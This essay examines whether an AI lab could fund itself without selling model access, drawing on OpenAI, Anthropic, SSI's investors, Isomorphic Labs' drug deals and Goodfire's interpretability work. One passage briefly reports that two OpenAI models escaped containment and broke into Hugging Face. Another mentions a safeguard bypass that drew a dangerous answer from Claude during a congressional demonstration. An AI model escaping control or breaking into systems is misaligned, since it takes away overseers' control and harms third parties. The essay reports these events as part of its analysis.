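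Early investors in OpenAI and Anthropic were much more patient than the argument for selling implies. OpenAI raised over $1.1 billion before it had a product, while saying publicly that it did not want to make products yet. Its investors and employees signed agreements that the company's mission came before their financial stake. Anthropic raised about $700 million before it released Claude. These are large sums for companies without sales, but neither would cover the $2.4 billion plan to train one model and study it for three years.

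These investors could accept delayed returns. OpenAI told them in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them. Microsoft also invested because it was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. A lab that only studied its models could offer investors neither future sales nor technology for their own products. Even OpenAI, which could promise both, found within about a year that it needed revenue to raise its next round.

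A lab that needs revenue doesn't have to sell its best model. One LessWrong commenter reported hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front so its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. A lab could follow this policy by keeping its newest model for research and selling the previous one.

OpenAI's current products suggest that a second-best model can attract customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Sol scored less than 0.5% below Astra on a programming test and cost about a fifth as much to run, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's own employees use Sol as their default model. But Sol also sells for a quarter of Astra's price per word processed, and a lab that offered only older models would have to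 compete with everyone else's cheap ones as a smaller, slower version of Anthropic.

### What a lab learns from its customers

From the beginning, OpenAI gave a safety reason for selling. In its 2020 announcement it argued that deploying powerful AI safely would be hard to get right, and that working with customers would show it what goes wrong in practice. Four years later it wrote that its first product had taught it how much real-world safety differs from what it had expected in the lab. Anthropic made a related argument in *Core views*, that safety research was not enough and somebody had to build an organisation that knows how to put it into real systems quickly.

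Customers find things that employees miss. OpenAI admitted in 2020 that it could not anticipate every consequence of its models, and by the end of 2024 it had over 300 million weekly users, far more people than any lab could hire as testers. But much of what OpenAI expected to learn was about misuse, such as spam, harassment and disinformation, which a lab without users doesn't face. Knowledge of this misuse would help other developers, but a study-only lab has little reason to put a model on the market just to collect it.

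Some of the most alarming discoveries of 2026 came from inside the labs. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that in July two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through its own tests, before any customer had used it. A study-only lab could run tests like these, but it would have to accept the risk that a model does harm outside the lab before anyone deploys it, as happened with Hugging Face.

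### Influence over rivals and governments

Anthropic's policy work began before it had a product. Jack Clark, who led its policy team, described this work in a March 2023 LessWrong reply. He had testified in the US Senate in 2022, while Anthropic was still withholding Claude from release. He also demonstrated Claude to a group of members of Congress interested in AI. To show how weak current safeguards were, he bypassed them and got the model to respond cooperatively when he asked how to make rabies airborne. Clark expected policymakers to give more weight, as the stakes rose, to labs that had helped them early on.

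Lawmakers wanted to hear from people who understood the technology and could demonstrate it, and a study-only lab could do both. A company with billions in revenue can probably get more meetings, and may matter more to a government that cares about jobs and exports. It also has more to lose from regulation, so officials have more reason to doubt its advice. Clark said his team tried to point out facts unfavourable to Anthropic, such as the significant safety problems of large models.

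Influence over rivals seems to depend more on having a product. In September 2026, Anthropic's executives called on AI developers to slow down, and Altman endorsed the proposal. Anthropic could offer to slow down in return. A study-only lab would have much less to bargain with because it has no product to delay. But OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after the endorsement. InfoCity reports that it was OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "high" risk level for the ability to speed up AI development.

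### Whether selling speeds up competition

In its 2024 account, OpenAI counted the competition it had inspired, including rival chatbots and freely available models, among its achievements. Many people who worry about AI safety consider this the main harm OpenAI has done, and they have made the same charge against Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter argued that the two labs that claimed to care most about safety were speeding up AI progress by racing each other, and that slowing the race should be one of Anthropic's highest priorities.

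Other commenters thought Anthropic deserved credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, when it could have attracted a lot of attention and investment. One objected that the restraint might have achieved nothing, guessing, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This possibility raises a problem for any lab that trains models and keeps them private. Once rivals learn that something is possible, they have a strong reason to try it, and they may not need to know how the first lab did it.

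A defender of Anthropic ranked a lab's options by how much they speed up AI development. From least to most, they were building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, demonstrating one publicly, and releasing one to customers. A study-only lab would probably fall somewhere in the middle, because it would have to publish findings to be useful and staff who moved to other companies would take knowledge with them.

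Even interpretability research can help rivals. Another commenter cited Hyena, a Stanford model design that handles much longer texts and takes less compute to train, and whose designers credited progress in interpretability. An Anthropic employee replied that the company does not assume any area of research is safe to publish, and weighs the benefits and risks of each release.

The commenters mostly discussed publicity, but sales also speed up competition by paying for it. Anthropic's customers, for example, paid for the fivefold growth in its research compute. Each successful product makes the next, more capable model affordable and gives rivals a reason to raise money to catch up. This is a strong objection to the claim that a lab must sell to do safety research, because the sales may create more danger than the research removes. But it doesn't prove that one more seller makes much difference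 to the competition. OpenAI and Google were already racing by 2023, and Anthropic's customers might have gone to them if Anthropic hadn't been selling.

### How deployed models pay for withheld ones

GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a valuable product. It was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had planned to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and gave up the income from it by shelving it. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, had launched two more GPT-6 models the week before, and said that others would follow soon. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

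OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-6.1 Astra cost, and its customers may not have paid the full cost, because OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025. Anthropic's customers cover a larger share of its costs. The $2.4 billion plan for a single model would take about 7% of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic made an operating loss in that period, so it would have to take the money from other spending, but it could fund the plan without asking any new funders.

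A lab can also partially withhold a model and still earn some revenue from it. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra only to a limited group of businesses, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before others could exploit them. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

A study-only lab would have to raise tens of billions of dollars to train a frontier model every year, whereas a lab with customers trains such models anyway and can reserve one for its researchers. For someone who wants researchers to study frontier models in private, this may be the best argument for selling access to models.

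Commercial developers withhold models for short periods and for different reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's standard for release, then worked on making its next models safer. Anthropic withheld its only major model in 2022 for less than a year, while investors covered its costs.

### Necessity or choice

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle why the company changed. It accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a federal jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Musk said he would appeal. The Associated Press notes that people still disagree about how much the desire for profit drove the change.

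OpenAI needed billions because it wanted to build AGI and compete with Google. Given those goals, its leaders were probably right that donations would not be enough. Even if the funders had paid the full $1 billion they pledged, the money would have covered only about a tenth of what OpenAI expected AGI to cost. But a lab that wanted only to understand advanced AI would not have needed to keep up with Google. It might have trained one large model every few years, or worked on models slightly behind the frontier.

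Taking investors' money in 2019 also made it much harder for OpenAI to avoid selling in 2020. It had promised its investors a return, however distant, and it needed more investment. It could have kept looking for donors or asked governments for funding. Nobody knows whether that would have worked, and OpenAI's leaders had some reason to doubt it after missing their donation target by half.

Anthropic seems to have had more choice, at least about when to deploy. It says it released Claude when it did because the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. Nothing in *Core views* suggests that it was running out of money, though a young company has little reason to disclose that. But its investors would have wanted a product eventually, and the next model was about to cost much more.

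Neither company sought funding on a promise never to deploy its models, so their histories cannot show that a lab that did so would fail. OpenAI's early years on donations come closest to a test. The $137 million in cash it received would cover a little over a quarter of the $500 million final run assumed above.

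## The case for patient investors: Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised roughly $8 billion, several times what OpenAI and Anthropic together raised before they had anything to sell. Two and a half years after its founding, it does not appear to have released a product. SSI is the best evidence that private investors will fund frontier AI research that has no customers.

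An investor may believe that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, would be worth far more than any chatbot. Such an investor has little reason to want a chatbot first, because serving customers uses up chips and building products uses up researchers' time. Early revenue is useful to them mainly as a sign of progress, and a lab can offer other signs, such as results shown privately to funders. SSI has raised money three times on roughly these terms, so perhaps a study-only lab could do the same.

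### What SSI promised in 2024

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the board members who tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. He left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It claims its business model keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said SSI would not build other products along the way.

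This is close to what a study-only lab would say about its first few years, but SSI never promised to keep its models to itself, and it planned to sell one product much later. It also said it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, which is a very different aim from training models only to study them.

The statement mentions a business model but doesn't describe it. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, noted that it was unclear how SSI would pay its bills or earn its investors a return, but investors soon backed the company anyway.

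### The first $3 billion

In September 2024, SSI announced that it had raised $1 billion from investors including the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Martin Peers of The Information pointed out that SSI was three months old and had ten employees, while the other AI start-ups that had raised $1 billion or more were further along, with real products and businesses. SSI's chief executive told Reuters that the company would probably not have a product for a few years, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival*.

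Seven months later, SSI reportedly raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks (Agarwal, 2025, *Google, NVIDIA invest in OpenAI co-founder Ilya's SSI*). The company had still not released anything.

Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also invested in SSI, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025). Earlier that week, Alphabet had announced that its cloud business would supply SSI with the AI chips that Google designs. Alphabet was therefore investing in a customer that hoped to build something better than Google's own models. Reuters saw the funding as a sign of renewed interest among big technology companies in start-ups that need massive computing power.

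The $3 billion total would have covered the $2.4 billion plan to train one frontier model and study it for three years. So by April 2025, a lab with nothing to sell had raised enough within a year to be viable in the weakest sense.

### The Nvidia deal

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. In the joint announcement, Nvidia (2026) called its investment "substantial" but gave no figure. It said the money and access to its new Vera Rubin chips would let SSI increase its compute by an order of magnitude, and that the two companies would also work together on Nvidia's future hardware. SSI added on X that it would reach ten times its current compute within twelve months.

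The $5 billion figure comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg published it first, and a person briefed on the deal then told Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters that Nvidia would make an equity investment of that size. According to eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI*, a source told TechCrunch only that the investment was multiple billions of dollars. These accounts are consistent, and the figure is probably about right.

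Sources disagree about SSI's total funding. Sina Finance's *NVIDIA promises to invest $5 billion in a company* (2026) gives about $3 billion before the deal, or $8 billion with Nvidia's money. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* also gives $8 billion, citing The Economist. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion, while Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* puts it at around $7 billion before Nvidia invested. The $8 billion total matches the known rounds, whereas Calcalist's figure would require about $4 billion that does not appear in them.

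The valuation is even less certain, since neither company disclosed one in July. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, still used $32 billion, the price from fifteen months earlier. Nobody outside the deal seems to know what Nvidia paid per share.

According to the announcement, Nvidia invested "after obtaining rare access" to SSI's research, which SSI had kept secret from almost everyone else. This is perhaps the most useful detail for anyone planning a study-only lab, which would have no sales figures to show when it needed more money. SSI had none either, and it raised its largest sum by letting an expert investor look at its results.

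There are two reasons to be careful here. Nvidia was already an investor, having reportedly bought shares in 2025, and the deal came together within weeks, according to Seetharaman's sources. That is enough time for a serious technical review, but Nvidia had other reasons to agree.

### What a chip maker gets out of it

Nvidia can get back part of its investment by selling chips to SSI. This is likely, according to Globes, although the companies have not said whether SSI must spend the money on Nvidia's hardware.

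Suppose SSI spends all $5 billion on Nvidia's chips. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%, so the chips would cost Nvidia about $1.25 billion to supply. That would be its net cost for $5 billion of SSI's shares, and it would still do well if the shares lost half their value.

The calculation works only if Nvidia would not otherwise have sold those chips. If other customers are waiting for every chip it can make, a sale to SSI replaces a sale to someone else, and the shares cost Nvidia the full $5 billion. The actual cost is probably somewhere between these two cases. Nvidia may also have wanted to win over a customer that had agreed to use Google's chips the year before.

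A study-only lab could offer a chip maker the same orders, so chip makers are better prospects as investors than ordinary venture capital firms, which earn nothing until their shares gain value.

But a lab that relies on a supplier for money is exposed to the supplier's troubles. On the day of the SSI deal, Axios described reports that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre and separately finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion in chips. Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% by late morning, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default jumped. The SSI investment is tiny next to those sums, but there too a supplier is investing in its customer, and if one gets into trouble, both do. If lenders and shareholders force Nvidia to stop such investments and financing, labs without revenue would be among the first affected.

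### How long the money lasts

SSI spends very little on staff, so almost all the money can go to compute. Globes reports that it has hired over 50 people, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. At the $1 million per person assumed earlier, they would cost about $50 million a year, and even at ten times that rate, $500 million.

Sutskever made a broader version of this argument in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and its rivals had raised far more. Sutskever said that much of the rivals' compute goes to running models for customers, that they also need engineers and salespeople, and that their researchers spend time on product features. He said that after subtracting all of this, the difference in what is left for research is a lot smaller.

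We can check this for one rival, Anthropic, from its accounts. In the first half of 2025, only about half of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and its own use of Claude, so Sutskever had a point. But customers' payments also let a lab buy many more chips, and a year later Anthropic spent about twice as much on research compute in six months as SSI had raised in total before the Nvidia deal.

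Sutskever's second reason not to worry, he told Patel, was that a lab with a different idea does not need the largest possible computer to show that the idea works. He divides recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, when developers mostly made the same kind of model bigger. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expects another age of research from 2026. If he is right, a small lab with better ideas can compete with a large one for a while.

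"A while" turned out to be the eight months between the interview and the Nvidia deal. In July 2026, SSI wrote that "our research is worth scaling" and set out to multiply its compute by ten in a year, much faster than the threefold or fourfold growth at the largest developers. It had presumably tested its ideas cheaply, as planned, but building something large with them was going to be expensive for SSI too.

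If SSI trained a new frontier model every year and costs tripled each time, as assumed earlier, its $8 billion would run out early in the third year. If SSI stayed a year behind the frontier, the money would last three years but not four. These figures are for a lab that copies the usual approach, so they may be wrong for SSI, which says it is doing something different. But they suggest that a lab without revenue would have to raise more money even after raising $8 billion.

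### Straight to superintelligence, or gradually

Patel also asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever defended the idea but no longer sounded committed to it. He said it is very good for a lab to be insulated from day-to-day competition, because companies in the market face difficult trade-offs. A lab outside the market, he argued, can concentrate on research and enter only when it is ready.

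He then gave two reasons why SSI might change the plan:

- Superintelligence might take a long time to build. He called this reason pragmatic, and it is easy to see the financial side of it, since somebody has to pay for the extra years.
- He sees a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. People find it hard to imagine very capable AI from essays about it, and he thought that governments and companies would behave differently once they saw the real thing.

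Patel also argued that release helps make AI safe. Engineers made aeroplanes safer largely by finding faults in use and correcting them, he said, and he could not think of a field where people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for working with customers. Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. Even in the straight-shot plan, he said, the release would be gradual, and the open question was what to release first.

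His idea of superintelligence also depends on deployment. He compared it to a very bright, eager teenager who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. It would not start out knowing how to do every job, and it would have to act in the world to become useful. SSI would therefore need deployment even if it had unlimited money, which makes its approach very different from microscope AI.

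When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the company was focusing on research for now and the answer would reveal itself. Investors accepted this from him, and Nvidia invested again eight months later.

### The model that was due in August

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management is an SSI investor, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, reports that Martin Casado posted on 25 August that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. Casado did not name the developer, but he is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI. Another commentator repeated what he called unverified rumours that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough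 in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its initial training.

Globes reported the next day that Baker expected the launch by early the following week. It also reported that outside experts thought SSI had built a model that updates its own parameters while it reads a document. Ordinary models keep new information in a temporary window of text and lose it when the conversation ends. The model the experts described would fit Sutskever's picture of a system that learns on the job, but they were speculating, as SSI had not announced the model.

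The launch does not seem to have happened. Singh's survey of neolabs, published on 22 October, describes SSI by its funding and goal and mentions no model. By early December there was still no sign of a public release, though SSI could have given a few outsiders private access. Two of the people who raised expectations in August work for SSI's investors and would gain from the excitement. Casado may have been talking about another company's model.

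Globes also reported an estimate that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It named several backers, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and Greenoaks, but not the source of the estimate, so this is weak evidence. It would be a little odd for Nvidia to lose patience a month after it examined the research and invested, but most of the venture capital firms had been waiting since 2024 or 2025, and some pressure from them would not be surprising.

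If they did apply pressure, Sutskever could probably resist it for some time. SSI has not published its ownership, but the reported figures allow a rough estimate. If both early valuations included the new money, the first investors bought 20% of the company and the second group about 6%. If Nvidia then added $5 billion to a company worth $32 billion, it bought about 14%. Allowing for dilution, the founders and staff would still own about 65%, including any shares kept by Gross, who left for Meta in 2025. They would own more if Nvidia paid a higher price. Investors may have negotiated other rights, and SSI will presumably want more of their money one day, but a 65% stake helps to explain how the company could let a publicly announced date pass without explanation.

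### How far a study-only lab could follow

SSI's investors have been more patient, and with larger sums, than the history of OpenAI and Anthropic would suggest. Other investors have been patient too: Singh reports that 29 neolabs raised a combined $23 billion over two years and that fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. An organiser of a study-only lab could fairly tell funders that it is now normal to have no product for the first two or three years.

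The comparison is weaker on how long investors will wait. SSI has existed for two and a half years, not much longer than the roughly two years Anthropic took to begin selling Claude. A study-only lab would need its investors to wait indefinitely.

SSI also had Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and later the GPT models. According to Calcalist, SSI has largely asked investors to trust him personally. Very few people could raise $1 billion with ten employees on that basis, and those who could might prefer to start a company like SSI.

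A study-only lab could more easily copy SSI's private demonstration. It could show investors what it had learned from smaller models before asking for money to train a large one, much as SSI tested its ideas before scaling them. But Nvidia presumably wanted signs that SSI could build a more powerful system, which SSI could sell and which would need a lot of chips. Evidence that a lab understands its models well would be worth less to Nvidia if the lab had promised not to sell them.

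A takeover could also repay investors in a lab that sells nothing. Globes carried a report that SSI turned down an acquisition offer from Meta, so SSI's backers have some reason to think a large company would buy them out. A buyer would want to use the models in its own products. If a lab's promise to use its models only for study still applied after the sale, the buyer would be paying only for the staff, tools and chips.

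SSI had ruled out very little, so Sutskever could tell Patel that the answer on revenue would reveal itself. A study-only lab would have to tell the same investors that it had already ruled out selling its model, the source of revenue most of them hope for.

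## The case for selling discoveries instead of model access

A lab can sell what it learns from a model without giving customers access to the model. Drug companies pay for promising molecules and care little whether they came from a chemist or a computer. If a frontier model contains knowledge that nobody else has, one medicine based on that knowledge could earn back the cost of the training run many times over.

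Isomorphic Labs already works roughly this way. Alphabet launched it from its AI subsidiary DeepMind in 2021, and it designs drugs with its own AI models and sells the designs. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round, which Greenoaks and Sequoia led and Andreessen Horowitz joined. Three of SSI's backers have therefore also invested in a company that sells discoveries.

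### Ways to charge for a finding

A lab can patent an invention and license it to a manufacturer in return for a royalty, which is a percentage of the manufacturer's sales. The lab doesn't need a factory, but its share is small, and it receives the money only once the product is on the market.

If the lab develops a discovery into a product itself, it keeps most of the profit. But it first has to pay for clinical trials if the product is a drug, or for pilot production if it is a new material. A lab that has just spent its money on a training run will struggle to pay for either.

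Contract research brings in money sooner, because a client pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. But it is also the easiest way for a lab to break a promise never to deploy its models, because using a model to answer clients' questions counts as selling access to it. To stay study-only, a lab would have to choose its own questions, or sell its researchers' skill at analyzing models rather than access to its own models.

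The lab can also keep a finding secret and profit from using it. This suits a manufacturer that discovers a cheaper process, but a lab that only studies its models has no factory to use it in. The main exception is a cheaper way to train models, which would cut the lab's own costs.

Drug deals often combine several kinds of payment. The buyer pays upfront on signing and may cover some research costs. It then owes milestone payments if, for example, a drug enters trials or wins approval, and royalties if the drug sells.

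### What drug companies have paid Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs signed its first two deals in January 2024. According to Isomorphic Labs (2024), Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront, up to $1.7 billion in milestones, and royalties of up to "low double digits". Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront, some of the research costs, and up to $1.2 billion in milestones for drugs against three targets. Goodwin's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024) gives Novartis's royalties as mid-single to low double digits.

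Isomorphic Labs (2024) put the potential value of the two deals at nearly $3 billion, excluding royalties. The upfront payments came to $82.5 million, less than 3% of that, and Isomorphic Labs gets the rest only if its designs work.

Most of the conditions are still far from being met. No Isomorphic molecule had been given to a person when The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* profiled the company in 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Isomorphic Labs and Google DeepMind, had aimed to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025, but Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) reports that the company moved the date to the end of 2026. In November the company still described its first drugs as heading towards trials. It may have earned some milestone payments for early laboratory work, but it cannot have earned any for results in patients.

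Isomorphic Labs' customers seem satisfied. In February 2025, after a year of seeing what the lab could do, Novartis added up to three more research programmes on the original terms. Johnson & Johnson signed in January 2026 without disclosing the price, and MSD (known as Merck in the United States) followed in November. These companies have large research departments and wouldn't keep paying for designs that their chemists found useless.

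Investors have put in far more than customers, however. Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion from outside investors since March 2025, over ninety times the two upfront payments it has disclosed. Before that, it relied on Alphabet. Counting the payments from Johnson & Johnson and MSD would narrow the gap, but probably not close to parity. Investors are mainly paying for drugs that the company hopes to sell later, including those it is developing for itself.

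Under the deal described in Isomorphic Labs (2026), MSD will pay for trials, manufacturing and marketing, and Isomorphic Labs will get royalties. Isomorphic Labs can also pay part of the development costs in return for a higher royalty, which it can afford with $5 billion of new money. A study-only lab would face the same choice, but if it needed its cash for the next training run, it would have to accept the lower rate.

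### Seventy-five deals a year

Suppose a study-only lab needs $3 billion a year, which on the earlier assumptions would pay for the research compute behind a $1 billion final run. At $40 million upfront per deal, about the average of the Lilly and Novartis payments, the lab would have to sign 75 deals a year. Isomorphic Labs has announced four partners in just under three years, and at that pace it would need more than fifty years to sign 75.

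Milestone payments reduce the number of deals the lab needs, but they take a long time to arrive. The Lilly and Novartis deals include an average of $1.45 billion each in potential milestone payments. Most drug candidates fail, so a rough guess is that the lab would collect 5% of this, spread evenly over ten years. Each deal would then be worth $112.5 million, and 27 new deals a year would eventually cover the budget.

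In the first year, those 27 deals would bring in about $1.3 billion. Income would not reach $3 billion until the tenth year, and by then the lab would have needed about $8.5 billion from other sources, slightly more than SSI has raised. The gap would probably be larger, because the biggest milestone payments tend to come last. The calculation also keeps the budget at $3 billion for ten years, while the cost of staying at the frontier may be tripling every year.

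Royalties take even longer. At a rate of 10%, a drug with annual sales of $1 billion pays the lab $100 million a year, so the lab would need thirty such drugs. A lab that owned its drugs outright would need far fewer. A handful of medicines sell more than $10 billion a year, and one of those could pay for the whole lab. This is the best argument for discovery revenue, but the lab couldn't plan a budget around such a drug and would need other funding until the trials ended.

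Deals look more useful to a lab that trains one model and then stops. The $2.4 billion plan described earlier would need a total of 60 upfront payments of $40 million, rather than 75 a year. Ten would cover a sixth of the cost. But a lab that signed ten deals would spend much of its staff's time on drug design, and its funders might wonder whether it was still studying the model.

### Reading a model and running it

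Isomorphic Labs makes its discoveries by running its models. In the MSD deal, it will predict how molecules behave and deliver designs against a cancer target, partly using MSD's data. A study-only lab could not sign a deal like this, because it would be selling its model's outputs on demand. It could run its model on drug targets it chose itself and then sell the finished molecules. This still would not be microscope AI, because the lab would be using the model's answers.

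Goodfire's work with Prima Mente fits the microscope proposal much better. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA and the chemical marks that cells attach to it. It then used the model to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments in the blood. Its data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. The model detected Alzheimer's well, but Prima Mente did not know which signals it was using. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* explains that Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of candidates before it could test any in the laboratory and move towards regulatory approval.

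Goodfire's researchers first trained small classifiers, called probes, to find what information the model's internal activity contained. The activity accurately encoded each fragment's length and chemical marks, but held much less information about where in the genome the fragment came from. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and traced which of its features led to a diagnosis. Nine features had most of the effect on the diagnosis, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to chemical marks on DNA but not to fragment length.

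They then tried to detect the disease without the model. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 numbers per person. They put the 11 most consistently useful numbers into a simple formula, which scored the 0.78 reported earlier. Formulas they built the same way from chemical marks, or from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, scored 0.55 and 0.54, close to guessing. A formula with all three kinds of data scored 0.84, but only 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's data, which suggests that it does not just detect any brain disease.

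With 25 people in the test, the margins of error overlap so much that even the ranking of the formulas could be due to chance. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

People got a usable idea from a model's internals and no longer need the model to apply it. This is what attracts safety researchers to microscope AI, but it is a drawback for the lab's finances. A customer who rents access to a model has to pay again next month, while one who has learned to measure fragment length can keep doing it without paying the lab again.

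Goodfire has also given some of its findings away. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* describes a project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that interpreted a genomics model to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Goodfire released the predictions for all 4.2 million variants in the public ClinVar database as an open resource. It also found that Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, had formed something like a map of the tree of life, and published this finding in *Nature*.

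It sells such readings to organisations that train or adapt their own models. A study-only lab could sell the same service, but the income grows with the number of skilled people doing the work, so it is more likely to help with salaries than to pay for a frontier training run. The largest rewards go to whoever turns the finding into a product. Prima Mente, which owns the model, wants to get a test approved and, according to the trade publication GEN, also hopes to design its own drugs.

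Isomorphic Labs and Prima Mente both trained specialised models on biological data, and a study-only lab that wanted to fund itself through drug discoveries might do better to copy them.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Information is hard to sell. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

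The valuable part of the Alzheimer's finding, for example, fits into one sentence: look at the length of the DNA fragments. A seller who tells a potential buyer this has given most of the value away, but if she says only that she has found a new marker for Alzheimer's, the buyer has to trust her. Arrow expected buyers in this position to go by the average value of similar information they had bought before. A lab with no record of useful discoveries would therefore get low offers even for a very good one.

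Two companies can get around the paradox by signing a confidentiality agreement before they talk, and SSI gave Nvidia a private look at its research before Nvidia invested. Isomorphic Labs avoids much of it by selling designs that it has not made yet. The upfront payment covers some of the work, and the buyer makes the milestone payments only after it can see whether the drug is any good. The small upfront payments therefore make sense, and better negotiation might not raise them by much. But the lab carries most of the risk and waits years for most of the money.

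Arrow thought inventors could hedge this kind of risk only in part. The one imperfect remedy he saw in private business was for large corporations to run many projects, each small relative to the company's revenue, so that the successes paid for the failures. A drug company can do this, but a study-only lab spends most of its budget on a single training run.

Arrow noted that any buyer can also reproduce information at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly, and that even secret information leaks when somebody uses it or when employees change jobs. A discovery's appropriability is the share of its value that the discoverer can capture as income. Arrow expected it to be lowest for basic research, which is useful mainly for making further discoveries. In his example, someone discovers that a metal resists heat. A patent might make people pay to use that metal, but another inventor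 who then tests related metals has also used the discovery, without paying for it.

Arrow also worked out what an inventor could earn if nobody could copy the invention. Suppose that competing firms make a product for $60 a unit and sell 40 million units a year at that price, and an invention cuts the cost to $50. The inventor can charge a royalty of up to $10 a unit, or $400 million a year, because the firms would go back to the old method if the royalty were any higher.

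Now suppose that one company controls the market instead. It already charges more than $60 and sells fewer units, so it saves less from the lower cost. If customers would buy 100 million units at a price of zero, and a million fewer for every dollar added, the monopolist's yearly profit rises from $400 million to $625 million. It would pay at most $225 million a year for the invention. (The numbers are mine to illustrate; the comparison is Arrow's.)

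Drug companies often hold patents on the treatments that a new drug would replace. A smaller rival with no old product to protect may therefore have more reason to buy a study-only lab's discovery, though it may also have less money.

### What a patent can protect

Patents work best for new things that somebody has made, such as a molecule or a material. American courts do not allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas, and they treat mathematics as abstract. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected patents on a way of adjusting a drug's dose by measuring its breakdown products in the patient's blood. The court held that the link between those measurements and the right dose was a law of nature, and that the remaining steps were routine.

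A company that discovered a link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease would have trouble stopping others from using that fact. It could still try to patent a new laboratory technique for measuring fragment length, or keep the details of its formula secret.

US patent law requires a human inventor. In 2022, an appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the only inventor on two applications. People who use AI can still get patents, but at least one of them must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete invention. If a model proposes a molecule and a chemist merely makes it, a rival could argue that no human invented it.

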